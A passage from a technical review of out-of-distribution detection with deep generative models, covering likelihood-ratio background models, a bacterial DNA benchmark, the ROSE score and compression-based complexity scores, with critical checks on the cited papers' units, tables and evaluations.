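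Independent noise suits images less well, because it disrupts the smooth transitions between neighbouring pixels, which are common to nearly all pictures, but leaves large shapes visible. A person can still recognise a shirt after noise has replaced three pixels in ten. *Likelihood Ratio Outlier Detection with PixelCNN++*, a worked example from the open-source library Alibi Detect, trains both models on Fashion-MNIST and draws samples from them. The samples from the in-distribution model look like the clothing in the dataset, and those from the background model look like clothing with noise added.

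Noise also prevents the two models from fitting the background equally well. At μ = 0.3, an ideal background model never gives a pixel value a probability above 0.701, because any pixel might have been replaced. The in-distribution model can give a blank pixel in an empty region a probability close to 1, so each such pixel can add as much as 0.355 to the LLR, in natural-log units. This raises the LLR of pictures with many predictable pixels, which plain likelihood also favours. In Alibi Detect's version, with μ = 0.2, the threshold between clothing and digits was an LLR of about 97. In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, however, the LLRs of digits were concentrated around zero, so this effect evidently depends on the networks and their training.

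The independence assumption is doubtful for both kinds of data. The amount of blank space in a Fashion-MNIST image depends on the garment, since a sandal fills less of the frame than a coat. Related bacteria tend to have similar proportions of the four DNA letters, so the proportions carry some information about where a fragment came from. Cancelling the background discards that information along with the nuisance variation.

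### Does the background dominate the likelihood?

The best evidence for the diagnosis comes from Fashion-MNIST, where blank pixels have the value zero and are easy to count. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's log-likelihood and its share of zero pixels. The images with the highest likelihoods were mostly sandals among the clothing and mostly 1s among the digits, both of which leave most of the frame empty.

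They also mapped how much each pixel contributed to the likelihood and the LLR in 16 images from each dataset. In both datasets, blank pixels dominated the likelihood, but the pixels of the garments and digits dominated the LLR. The images with the highest LLRs showed typical shirts and bags, and those with the lowest showed unusual items such as striped dresses and sandals with high straps. In the pixel maps from Alibi Detect, the likelihoods under the two models also cancel in blank areas.

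These results show that blank pixels strongly affect likelihood on Fashion-MNIST, but they don't show that background explains the problem in general. A picture with more blank pixels is also simpler, so the correlation fits the complexity explanation of Serrà and colleagues equally well. The evidence for colour photographs is thinner. Ren and colleagues mapped pixel contributions in the CIFAR-10 images with the highest likelihoods and again found that background pixels contributed heavily, but they had no simple count of background pixels to correlate with likelihood across the dataset.

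For DNA, the corresponding statistic is GC-content, the percentage of letters in a sequence that are G or C. It ranges from 16.5 to 75 per cent across bacteria. Ren and colleagues found that GC-content strongly affected a fragment's likelihood, so an unfamiliar bacterium could receive a high likelihood merely because of its letter frequencies. The LLR was roughly independent of GC-content.

### Results on images and bacteria

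Most tests of OOD detection pair one image dataset with another. Ren and colleagues also built a benchmark from the realistic task of recognising DNA from bacteria undiscovered when the classifier was trained. They downloaded 11,672 bacterial genomes and used the genus, the taxonomic rank above species, as the class. They took the in-distribution data from ten genera known before 2011, including *Escherichia*, *Salmonella* and *Mycobacterium*. They used sixty genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 as outliers for choosing settings, and sixty discovered later as test outliers.

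They cut the genomes into fragments of 250 letters, a common output length for sequencing machines, and sampled 100,000 fragments per genus. The familiar test fragments come from genomes released after 2016, so the test does not reuse training genomes. The density model is an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the letters in order. It predicted the next letter correctly 45 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing.

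The table gives AUROC for the three experiments, averaged over repeated runs. The "clean or perturbed" classifier is a network trained to distinguish the original training data from perturbed copies.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Known against new bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.626 |
| LLR, noise only | 0.973 | 0.931 | 0.732 |
| LLR, noise and L2 penalty | 0.994 | 0.930 | 0.755 |
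| Confidence of one classifier | 0.734 | 0.910 | 0.634 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.946 | 0.695 |
| Clean or perturbed classifier | 0.455 | 0.508 | 0.635 |

On Fashion-MNIST, likelihood alone almost always ranked out-of-distribution images above in-distribution ones. The ratio detected them almost perfectly and beat every method that Ren and colleagues compared it with. On CIFAR-10 the improvement over likelihood was nearly as large, but ensembles of 5 to 20 classifiers did slightly better, scoring 0.937 to 0.946. That difference is small given the ratio's standard error of 0.032 across runs. The classifiers were also trained with the CIFAR-10 category labels, which the density models did not use.

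For bacteria, the ratio gave the best result of any method in the paper, an AUROC of 0.755, but it still made many errors. At a true-positive rate of 80 per cent, its false-positive rate was 47 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for plain likelihood.

The image results also depend on details such as input scaling and training length. The Fashion-MNIST AUROC of 0.994 comes from networks given pixel values between 0 and 255. When Ren and colleagues rescaled the values to between −1 and 1 and trained for longer, the AUROC fell to 0.936. They suggest that the network's initialization affects how good a background model it learns. For CIFAR-10, rescaling gave more stable results, so they reported the results with rescaled inputs.

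The poor performance of the "clean or perturbed" classifier helps explain why the ratio works. With equal numbers of clean and perturbed inputs, an ideal classifier's log-odds equal the LLR, so if both methods learned their targets perfectly, they would be the same detector at any given μ. In practice, the ratio scored 0.994 on MNIST and the classifier scored 0.455.

Ren and colleagues suggest that features useful for spotting noise may not generalise to other outliers, and that density models learn more fundamental features of the data. The comparison is not exact, because they tuned the classifier's noise rate separately and used a different architecture. Still, a gap this large suggests that the ratio's success on digits depends on how the two density networks behave on images unlike their training data. That supports the view that the reference helps by sharing p_in's errors. The perturbed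 data do not resemble digits, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives no reason to expect good detection here.

### Close relatives of known bacteria

Ren and colleagues measured the genetic distance from each new genus to the nearest of the ten known ones, using the frequencies of short DNA words. Distant genera were easier to detect. The correlation between distance and AUROC was 0.570 for the likelihood ratio and 0.277 for an ensemble of 20 classifiers. The ratio beat the ensemble on about 40 of the 60 test genera.

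The exceptions include some of the closest relatives. For *Lelliottia*, at a distance of only 0.095, the ratio scored 0.535, barely above chance, while the ensemble scored 0.866. The ensemble also scored higher on *Tatumella*, 0.828 to 0.660, but the ratio scored higher on *Dietzia*, 0.796 to 0.306.

A plausible explanation is that the methods detect different kinds of unfamiliarity. *Lelliottia* belongs to the same family as *Escherichia* and *Salmonella*. Its DNA therefore contains many familiar patterns and gets a high density, but a classifier may have low confidence about which known genus to assign it to. *Dietzia* is related to *Mycobacterium* and to none of the other nine genera, so a classifier can confidently assign it to *Mycobacterium*. If this is right, combining the two scores might catch outliers that either one misses.

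The theory of the ratio would also lead us to expect the *Lelliottia* result. Changing letters at random produces sequences that differ from every known bacterium in an unstructured way, whereas a real relative of a known genus shares long stretches with it and differs in particular places. A reference model trained on random mutations does not represent this kind of outlier, so the ratio provides little basis for detecting it.

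### Later scores on the bacterial benchmark

The benchmark remained in use, mostly for methods based on classifiers. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) trained a transformer to fill in missing DNA letters, then fine-tuned it to classify the ten known genera. They scored fragments by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the model's features for an input lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for the features' spread. This gave an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.735 for the classifier's confidence.

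Fort and colleagues describe their result as an improvement on a previous best of 66 per cent, which is the score of a single classifier. The likelihood ratio in the 2019 paper had already scored 0.755, so the improvement over that paper was about 0.02. Their method also had more information, because the pre-training included unlabelled validation data, which in this benchmark contain unfamiliar genera, and they used validation outliers to choose which saved version of the network to test.

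The choice of network version made a large difference. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Mahalanobis score peaked at 0.775 early in fine-tuning and fell to 0.559 by the end. The paper's relative Mahalanobis distance, a likelihood ratio computed on the network's features, was more stable and finished at 0.720. Without outliers to guide the choice of network version, none of these classifier scores beats the 2019 ratio.

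Training on real examples of the test outliers helps much more. Fort and colleagues added a few labelled fragments from each of the 60 test genera to the training data of a small classifier. Ten fragments per genus raised the AUROC to 0.86, and their best result was 0.885. This approach suits a laboratory that has already found some of the unfamiliar bacteria, but it doesn't show how to recognise a genus that nobody has seen, which was the benchmark's original purpose.

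More recent genomics papers report high scores on easier tasks. *METAGENE-1* (2025) describes a large model trained on metagenomic DNA, which comes from mixtures of many organisms. A threshold on the model's average loss clearly separated metagenomic sequences from human, mouse and random ones. This test uses ordinary likelihood with no reference model, and it works because the outliers are so different. The losses on human and mouse DNA were closer to those on random sequences than to those on the training data. The bacterial benchmark is harder because its new genera are scattered among the known ones on the tree of life.

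*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) used three ways of estimating a network's uncertainty to distinguish viral from human sequences. They reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.89 and caught 26 to 40 per cent of the viral sequences at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The viral sequences contain more A and T than the human ones. A background model is meant to cancel the effect of such letter frequencies, so using one here could remove useful evidence. The paper does not test how much its detectors relied on letter frequencies.

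### How easy is the tuning?

Ren and colleagues chose μ and λ by measuring AUROC on validation outliers that differed from the final test outliers. For Fashion-MNIST, they used NotMNIST, a collection of letters in many typefaces. As a substitute for real outliers, they also tried in-distribution images with 2 per cent of the pixels replaced at random. They concluded that the settings are easy to tune, but their results support this much better for DNA than for images.

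The table gives AUROC on both kinds of validation outlier for every setting they tried with Fashion-MNIST, from a single run of the experiment.

| Validation outliers | λ | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotMNIST letters | 0 | 0.358 | 0.426 | 0.795 |
| NotMNIST letters | 10 | 0.433 | 0.432 | 0.489 |
| NotMNIST letters | 100 | 0.414 | 0.777 | 0.798 |
| Simulated, 2 per cent noise | 0 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.856 |
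| Simulated, 2 per cent noise | 10 | 0.989 | 0.977 | 0.971 |
| Simulated, 2 per cent noise | 100 | 0.989 | 0.851 | 0.857 |

On the letters, six of the nine settings did worse than chance. The best setting, μ = 0.3 with λ = 100, reached an AUROC of 0.798 on the letters and 0.996 on the MNIST test digits. The scores also changed erratically. At μ = 0.3, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut the AUROC from 0.795 to 0.489, but raising λ to 100 brought the score back up to 0.798. A systematic effect of the penalty is unlikely to produce this pattern, so some of the variation probably comes from randomness in training.

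Tuning on the simulated outliers selected different values, μ = 0.1 and λ = 100. With these values the detector still scored 0.958 on MNIST, which Ren and colleagues take as evidence that tuning doesn't require real outliers. But it scored only 0.414 on the letters. A user who followed this procedure would have a detector that catches handwritten digits but usually ranks printed letters as more normal than clothing, and the validation score of 0.989 would not have revealed the problem.

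The mismatch arises because the simulated outliers and the background model's training data are both noisy pictures of clothing. High scores on these outliers show that the ratio detects noise, but they are little evidence that it detects clean pictures of something else.

Tuning was much more reliable on DNA than on images. Seventeen of the 20 combinations that Ren and colleagues tried scored above 0.70 on the validation genera. The worst score, 0.551, came from a mutation rate of 0.01 with no penalty, where the two models are nearly identical. To simulate outliers, they mutated 10 per cent of positions, because bacteria in the same family share about 90 per cent of their DNA letters on average. Random mutation imitates an unfamiliar bacterium better than random pixel noise imitates an unfamiliar picture, and tuning on the simulated sequences selected the same settings as tuning on the real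 validation genera, μ = 0.1 and λ = 10⁻⁴.

### Outliers that defeat perturbation

In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021, a different group from Choi, Jang and Alemi) tested whether a detector built with one kind of perturbation works on outliers in general. They used VAEs and Glow instead of PixelCNN++, so they tested the idea of a perturbed reference more than the exact 2019 detectors.

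One experiment used a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and varied the brightness of the CelebA faces it had to detect. Neither random noise nor blurring changes an image's overall brightness much, so the perturbed training data contain no information about this kind of variation. With random pixel noise as the perturbation, the ratio's AUROC was 0.010 for faces at a fifth of their normal brightness, 0.333 at normal brightness and 0.870 at 1.8 times normal brightness. With Gaussian blur, the AUROC instead fell as brightness increased, from 0.941 to 0.458 to 0.004. Two other kinds of blur also failed at normal brightness, with AUROCs of 0.373 and 0.324.

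Blurring did work well when the outliers were SVHN house numbers at normal brightness. Gaussian blur scored 0.947 and a blur that alters an image's frequency components scored 0.938, while random noise scored 0.050. The best perturbation therefore depends on the outliers, so choosing it requires knowing a good deal about them in advance.

Choi and colleagues also tested the random-noise ratio on a wider range of outliers, using the background settings with the highest AUROC on MNIST. The table compares some of the results with plain likelihood from the same VAEs. LSUN contains photographs of scenes, and single-colour images have the same value at every pixel.

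| Trained on | Tested against | VAE likelihood | VAE ratio | Glow ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.161 | 0.844 | 0.850 |
| Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | 0.999 | 0.624 | 0.147 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Single-colour images | 0.953 | 0.647 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.479 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.000 | 0.825 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.595 | 0.593 | 0.832 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single-colour images | 0.277 | 0.223 | 0.001 |

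The ratio fixed the well-known failure on MNIST when the models were trained on Fashion-MNIST, but it also worsened detectors that already worked. Using likelihood alone, the VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST detected nearly all SVHN images, but dividing by the background model reduced its AUROC from 0.999 to 0.624. On a mixture of all the outlier sets, the ratio scored 0.873 and plain likelihood 0.869, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. For the VAE trained on CIFAR-10, however, the ratio raised the overall score from 0.246 to 0.610.

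Glow's near-zero scores on single-colour images fit the earlier calculation about predictable pixels. A background model trained on noisy images gives a perfectly smooth image a low density because its training images contain noise throughout. The in-distribution model gives the same image a high density, so the LLR is high and the detector accepts the image. Adding noise to the background model's training data can make this kind of error worse.

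The SVHN results are hard to reconcile with the 0.931 that Ren and colleagues got from PixelCNN++. The architecture may be responsible, since the cancellation argument relies on comparing predictions pixel by pixel, which suits an autoregressive model best. Tuning may also matter, because Choi and colleagues chose their settings on MNIST, while Ren and colleagues used greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, which are closer to SVHN in size and content. The experiments do not separate these causes, but they show that the 2019 result does not necessarily hold for other density models.

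### A score from a single model

Choi and colleagues propose a score called ROSE that needs neither perturbed data nor a separately trained reference model. It estimates how much the trained model's parameters would have to change to accommodate a new input x. Let θ_0 be the parameters that best fit the training set, and θ_1 those that best fit the training set with x added. ROSE starts from the log ratio of the probability of θ_1 to that of θ_0, both given the enlarged dataset. A large value means that the model would have to change a lot to fit x.

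Refitting the network for every input would be far too slow, so they approximate the ratio near θ_0. Let s(x) be the gradient of log p(x | θ_0) with respect to the parameters, which is the direction of change that raises the likelihood of x fastest. Up to a constant factor, the approximate score is

s(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ s(x),

where F, the Fisher information matrix, is the average of s(x) s(x)ᵀ over the training data. Multiplying by F⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which training examples often pull the parameters. An input that pulls them in an unusual direction gets a high score, so high values of ROSE mark outliers, the opposite of the LLR.

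F has one row and one column for every parameter, and a network can have millions of parameters. Choi and colleagues therefore treat each layer separately and replace its block of F with an approximation that takes little computation to invert. They standardise each layer's score by its mean and standard deviation on the training data and use the largest result. Each input needs one backward pass through the network, and their implementation processed about 110 images per second on a single graphics card.

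ROSE was much more stable than the perturbation methods. On CelebA faces of varying brightness, its AUROC ranged from 0.774 to 0.976. With a VAE, it scored 0.995 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 0.907 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. It stayed above 0.5 on every image dataset tested, but scored only 0.526 on LSUN scenes with the VAE trained on CIFAR-10. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, it scored 0.562 on MNIST, where the noise-based ratio reached 0.850.

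ROSE has its own tuning problem, the choice of layers. Choi and colleagues used only the layers of Glow that mix colour channels. Including all the convolutional layers raised the score on MNIST digits from 0.562 to 0.733 but lowered it on SVHN from 0.951 to 0.835.

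## Lossless compressors as the reference

A background model trained on perturbed data requires a second network and a lot of tuning, which proved unreliable for images. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) instead use an ordinary file format such as PNG. They compress each image and subtract the file's size in bits from the number of bits that the in-distribution model would need. Simple images make small files, so the subtraction should cancel their likelihood advantage.

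### How a file size defines a probability

A lossless compressor turns each image x into a string of bits, C(x), from which a decompressor can restore the image exactly. Let |C(x)| be the length of the string, and suppose that no image's string is the beginning of another's, so that the decompressor can always tell where a file ends. Kraft's inequality then says that

Σ_x 2^(−|C(x)|) ≤ 1.

We can see why by imagining repeated tosses of a fair coin, written as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The sequence begins with C(x) with probability 2^(−|C(x)|). It cannot begin with the strings of two different images, because one string would then be the beginning of the other. The probabilities for all images therefore add up to at most one.

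A compressor therefore defines a reference density, p_ref(x) = 2^(−|C(x)|). An image that compresses to 8,000 bits has a probability of 2^(−8,000). The probabilities of all images may sum to less than one, because some bit strings are not valid files. Dividing by the sum would correct this and shift every LLR by the same constant. The shift leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged but matters for a fixed threshold.

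The complexity score of Serrà and colleagues is

S(x) = [−log₂ p_in(x) − |C(x)|] / D,

where D is the number of values in the image. This is the LLR in base 2 with its sign reversed, divided by D, so a high S marks an input as OOD. They derive it from Bayesian model comparison. If x came either from the trained model or from the compressor's implied distribution, and the two were equally likely beforehand, then S times D is the base-2 logarithm of the odds in favour of the compressor.

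Their paper gives the compressor's probability as 2^(−L(x)), where L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension. The exponent should use the total compressed size in bits, because with bits per dimension the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all images is far more than one. This error does not affect their rankings, since all their images have 3,072 dimensions.

### File size as a measure of complexity

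Serrà and colleagues use compressed size to estimate Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. No algorithm can compute this length for every x, but any lossless compressor gives an upper bound. The decompressor and the compressed file together form a program that outputs x, so the Kolmogorov complexity is at most the compressed size |C(x)| plus the length of the decompressor. The decompressor can be much larger than a small image. A raw CIFAR-10 image takes up 3,072 bytes, while a PNG decoder takes up many thousands. But the decompressor adds the same length for every image, so it does not change how images rank.

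The bound can also be far too high for particular images. A short program with a random-number generator can produce a screen of static, but no image format will recover that program, so the static will hardly compress. File size does reflect simpler kinds of regularity. *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* (2010) describes an experiment in which random images contained more and more uniform stretches, and the PNG size fell steadily, by about 310 bits from one image to the next.

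*What makes an image realistic?* (2024) also interprets S as a comparison between a model's likelihood and an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity, and takes the success of S as support for defining realism by such a comparison.

### What PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF exploit

Serrà and colleagues tried three lossless formats, which look for different regularities.

PNG predicts each byte from its neighbours to the left, above, and diagonally above and to the left, and stores the prediction errors. It then replaces repeated sequences with references to earlier copies and gives common values shorter codes. This works very well for flat colour and exact repetition. PNG does not predict one colour channel from another, although the channels of a photograph usually get brighter and darker together.

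JPEG2000's lossless mode first recombines the colour channels to remove much of what they share. A wavelet transform then splits the image into a coarse version and several layers of finer detail. In a smooth image, nearly all the detail values are close to zero and take few bits to store. Sharp edges take more bits because they leave large values in several layers.

FLIF, the newest of the three, also recombines the colour channels and predicts each pixel from its neighbours. It then builds a decision tree for each image and uses it to determine, based on the surrounding pixels, how to encode each prediction error. Its developers advertise files up to 53 per cent smaller than JPEG2000 files, and in the experiments by Serrà and colleagues it almost always produced the smallest file.

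### A worked pair

The PixelCNN++ that Ren and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.20 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 images and 2.15 on SVHN. In the table, one hypothetical image from each dataset has exactly these values, and the PNG sizes are invented for illustration.

| | CIFAR-10 photograph | SVHN house number |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution model, bits per dimension | 3.20 | 2.15 |
| PNG file, bits per dimension (invented) | 6.00 | 4.00 |
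| PNG file, bytes (invented) | 2,304 | 1,536 |
| S | −2.80 | −1.85 |

The house number has the higher likelihood, so a likelihood threshold would accept it before the photograph. It also has the higher S, so the complexity score correctly ranks it as more anomalous. The model uses about 8,600 fewer bits than PNG on the photograph but only about 5,700 fewer on the house number.

The correction depends on how well PNG compresses the image of the house number. If the file needed more than 4.95 bits per dimension (about 1,900 bytes), S would fall below −2.80 and the ranking would be wrong again, because a reference that compresses outliers badly makes them look in-distribution.

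### Does complexity explain the likelihoods?

Serrà and colleagues resized images from twelve datasets to 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, and measured their likelihoods under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by handwritten characters from Omniglot, MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing. Uniform random noise had the lowest, below TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs of objects, and a dataset of traffic sign photographs. Apart from the traffic signs, this is roughly how a person would rank the datasets from simple to complex.

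They then varied complexity directly. They took noise images and replaced each block of pixels with its average, using blocks 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. The widest block covers the whole image and leaves a single colour. The likelihood rose with each increase in block size. Since only the block size differed, they inferred that complexity strongly affects the likelihood.

But averaging also reduces contrast. Uniform noise has a standard deviation of about 74 grey levels. Averaging over blocks k pixels wide divides this by k, so at a width of 32 every image is nearly the same mid-grey. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of pixel variance, although the earlier experiment with faint noise on SVHN is evidence against variance as the explanation.

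The correlations between likelihood and file size are stronger evidence. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation with PNG size across all the datasets was −0.94 for Glow and −0.96 for PixelCNN++. With the other two formats it was between −0.90 and −0.94. Models trained on Fashion-MNIST gave weaker correlations, between −0.75 and −0.78. File size therefore accounted for around 60 per cent of the variance in their likelihoods, compared with 80 to 90 per cent for the CIFAR-10 models.

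Pooling such different datasets probably inflates the correlation, because single-colour images and noise are at opposite extremes of both measures. But the correlation does not depend entirely on these extremes, since Bomatter and colleagues still found a strong complexity bias when they plotted likelihood against PNG size for CIFAR-10 images alone, using a flow-matching model of CIFAR-10.

File size alone also reproduces the failure on SVHN. When Serrà and colleagues treated large files as anomalous, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.077, almost the same as the 0.083 from either network's likelihood. They suggest that file size could replace the likelihood with almost the same result, which holds for the simplest datasets but not for all of them. For traffic signs, Glow's likelihood scored 0.609 and file size 0.356. For CelebA faces, the scores were 0.621 and 0.414.

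S uses these differences. If likelihood were an exact function of file size, S would contain no information beyond file size. The traffic signs compress to slightly smaller files than CIFAR-10 photographs, yet the model gives them lower likelihoods. Their files are therefore smaller than their likelihoods would suggest, and S detects them with an AUROC of up to 0.955.

### Are the units consistent?

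Both terms of S must be in the same unit. Serrà and colleagues say they use base-2 logarithms throughout, but the average log-likelihoods they list for PixelCNN++ look like natural logarithms. Their value for CIFAR-10 test images is −2.21. If this were in bits, it would mean 2.21 bits per dimension, far better than the 3.20 that Ren and colleagues measured with the same type of network. If it is in natural units (nats), it converts to 3.19 bits per dimension, almost identical to Ren and colleagues' result.

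The value for noise, −8.22, is more believable in nats, where it corresponds to 11.9 bits, than in bits. No model can average fewer than 8 bits per dimension on uniform noise, so 8.22 bits would be nearly perfect, and a network trained on photographs should do much worse.

The list may simply be in a different unit from the scores. But if Serrà and colleagues subtracted bits from nats, they gave the file size about 1.44 times its proper weight. In the worked pair, this would widen the gap between the house number and the photograph from 0.95 to 1.27. The mistake would therefore make simple outliers easier for S to detect and complex ones harder. The published AUROCs are not enough to tell which happened. Later tests avoid the problem. *The Signal in the Noise* gives both terms in bits per dimension, and *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) in effect does the same by using base-2 likelihoods and sizes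 in bits.

### The choice of compressor matters

Serrà and colleagues call S parameter-free and report no large differences between compressors, except in a few isolated cases. The table gives their AUROCs for Glow. They computed these by comparing outliers with images the model was trained on, which is a problem discussed below.

| Trained on | Tested against | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
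| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.683 | 0.757 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 0.953 | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |

One of the isolated cases is the standard test of Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, where detection ranges from near-perfect to chance depending on the format. JPEG2000 is the best of the three on SVHN and the worst on MNIST. A possible explanation is that JPEG2000's wavelet and colour transforms suit house numbers, which are smooth and have similar colour channels, better than PNG does. Digits consist of thin strokes on black, whose edges take many bits to encode with a wavelet transform. If JPEG2000 makes needlessly large files for digits, S is too low and the digits are mistaken for clothing. Serrà and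 colleagues did not test this explanation.

They suggest that better compressors will detect outliers better, but the table barely supports this. FLIF usually makes the smallest files, yet JPEG2000 detects outliers better on four of the five CIFAR-10 tests. By the mean-gap formula, a compressor helps when it compresses outliers well and inliers comparatively poorly.

The format is therefore another setting, and choosing it well requires some knowledge of the outliers. One way to avoid the choice is to compress each image with several formats and use the smallest file. Serrà and colleagues tried this and saw no clear difference, because FLIF nearly always produced the smallest file. The combination is still a valid code if the file also records which format it uses, which takes at most two bits for three formats. As with the equal mixture in the Gaussian example, an input then has to look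 familiar against every reference. *Shaken, and Stirred* also uses the smallest file, choosing among PNG, FLIF and JPEG, but ordinary JPEG files discard detail, so their sizes are not code lengths for the exact image.

Two of the paper's other tables are captioned as using PNG, but their scores for the full-size Glow match the FLIF column above in every row. For SVHN, both list 0.950, while the direct comparison lists 0.787 for PNG. The captions or the entries must be wrong.

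One of these tables compares Glow models of three sizes, and the SVHN score rises with size from 0.765 to 0.783 to 0.950. Serrà and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models detect outliers better. But the middle score is close to the 0.787 that the largest model gets with PNG. The jump to 0.950 therefore probably comes from a change of compressor, which would make the gain from model size slight.

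The other mislabelled table compares S with a simple two-sided test, which measures how far an input's log-likelihood is from the average. On SVHN with Glow, this test scores 0.845. That is better than the PNG version of S, which scores 0.787, although the test appears clearly worse in the table, where S scores 0.950. On CelebA the two-sided test scores only 0.458, and S is better with any of the three formats.

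### Training images in the evaluation

A detector's AUROC should compare OOD inputs with in-distribution inputs that the model has not seen. Serrà and colleagues instead scored the training images of the in-distribution dataset. They state this in their results section, though it is easy to miss. Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020) report in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* that Serrà and colleagues confirmed it to them in correspondence.

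Computing S on training images makes detection look easier than it is. Training raises the likelihoods of those images in particular, so their S values are lower than those of new images from the same source. Part of the measured difference between CIFAR-10 and an outlier dataset therefore arises because the model was trained on those CIFAR-10 images. Serrà and colleagues' comparison with earlier methods is also unfair, because those methods used held-out images.

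A check in their own paper, which treated CIFAR-10 test images as outliers, allows a rough estimate of the effect. A perfect evaluation would give 0.5. With FLIF, S gave 0.618 for Glow and 0.514 for PixelCNN++, while likelihood alone gave 0.564 and 0.506. The model's advantage on its training images is small compared with the spread in likelihood between simple and complex images. S removes much of that spread, which makes the advantage easier to see.

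The effect is serious for near-OOD data. Glow with FLIF scored 0.736 on CIFAR-100, but 0.618 on new images from CIFAR-10 itself. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spreads, using held-out images for comparison would lower the CIFAR-100 figure to about 0.63. The SVHN figure would fall only from 0.950 to about 0.91, so most of the improvement over likelihood would remain. These are estimates, and no one has repeated the original experiment with its own models. Serrà and colleagues could not supply their training code or models when Schirrmeister and colleagues asked.

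Schirrmeister and colleagues found that AUROCs for training and held-out images can differ substantially, depending on how the model was trained. They therefore wrote their own version of the method. Using Glow, PNG and held-out images, it scored 0.754 on SVHN, not far below the original 0.787. The original FLIF scores have continued to appear in comparison tables, including one from 2023, without any note about the training images.

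### Is a compressor universal?

No lossless compressor can be equally suited to all inputs, although Serrà and colleagues describe the compressor as a universal model, suited to all possible inputs and not biased towards any type of content. By Kraft's inequality, at most one in 1,024 of all possible images can shrink by ten bits or more. PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF are useful because they assign their short files to images in which neighbouring pixels are similar, and people mostly store such images.

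The compressor is universal only in the weaker sense that it does not depend on the training data. This is convenient because the same PNG library works with any image model and needs no training or outliers. But p_ref still encodes an assumption about what outliers look like, and the MNIST scores show how much that assumption can matter.

Serrà and colleagues tested only images, though they expect lossless compressors for audio and text to work in the same way. Bomatter and colleagues object that the complexity estimate can be arbitrary and that less standard kinds of data may lack a good compressor.

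### Do inliers always score lower?

The theory behind S has to account for both simple and complex outliers. For a simple outlier, the compressor gives a high probability that offsets the model's. Serrà and colleagues argue that for a complex one, both probabilities are low, but the compressor predicts the image better than the model. But data like the training set "will always be better predicted" by the trained model.

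This last claim is plausible but not sufficient. A network trained on photographs learns regularities that PNG misses, and many of them also hold for unfamiliar photographs. It can therefore save more bits over PNG on an outlier than on an inlier. Even in the original experiments, which used training images in a favourable way, PixelCNN++ with FLIF scored only 0.535 on CIFAR-100. On TinyImageNet it scored 0.589, below plain likelihood's 0.642. Serrà and colleagues call this the only case in which S did worse than likelihood, but PixelCNN++ with JPEG2000 is another, scoring 0.514 on CIFAR-100 against 0.526 for likelihood.

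S is more likely to miss complex outliers than simple ones, because it subtracts file size from the anomaly score and complex images have larger files. This helps when inliers are complex and outliers simple, as with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. When the inliers are simpler, likelihood alone usually works, and the subtraction can make detection fail. The original experiments could hardly show this with colour photographs, because they only used models trained on CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST. Bomatter and colleagues trained a flow-matching model on CelebA faces and found that subtracting the PNG size lowered its AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 0.728 to 0.224.

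### Zero as a threshold

Serrà and colleagues suggest that one could flag an input whenever S is above zero, because S is a log odds. They did not test this rule, since they evaluated S by AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

The rule guarantees a bound on false alarms if p_in is the exact density of the inliers. The average of p_ref(x)/p_in(x) over inliers is then at most one, so the ratio can reach 2^k for at most a fraction 2^(−k) of them. For example, at most one inlier in 1,024 will have a file ten or more bits smaller than the model's code. A real model is not exact, but false alarms should still be rare.

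A threshold of zero will miss most outliers. The house number in the worked example has an S of −1.85, even though S ranks it correctly against the photograph. For S to exceed zero, PNG would have to compress the image to less than 2.15 bits per dimension, or about 826 bytes, and image formats seldom shrink a photograph to so small a fraction of its raw size. Noise takes about 8 bits per dimension to store and, if the published figure is in nats, 11.9 under PixelCNN++, so its S is close to +4 and the rule would catch it.

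Serrà and colleagues also propose setting the threshold from the distribution of S over the training set. This would give too many false alarms, because new inliers score higher than training images, as the check with CIFAR-10 test images showed. Using held-out inliers avoids the problem. One can also tune the threshold on known outliers, if there are any, but the method's main attraction is that it does not need them.

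### A penalty for complex inputs

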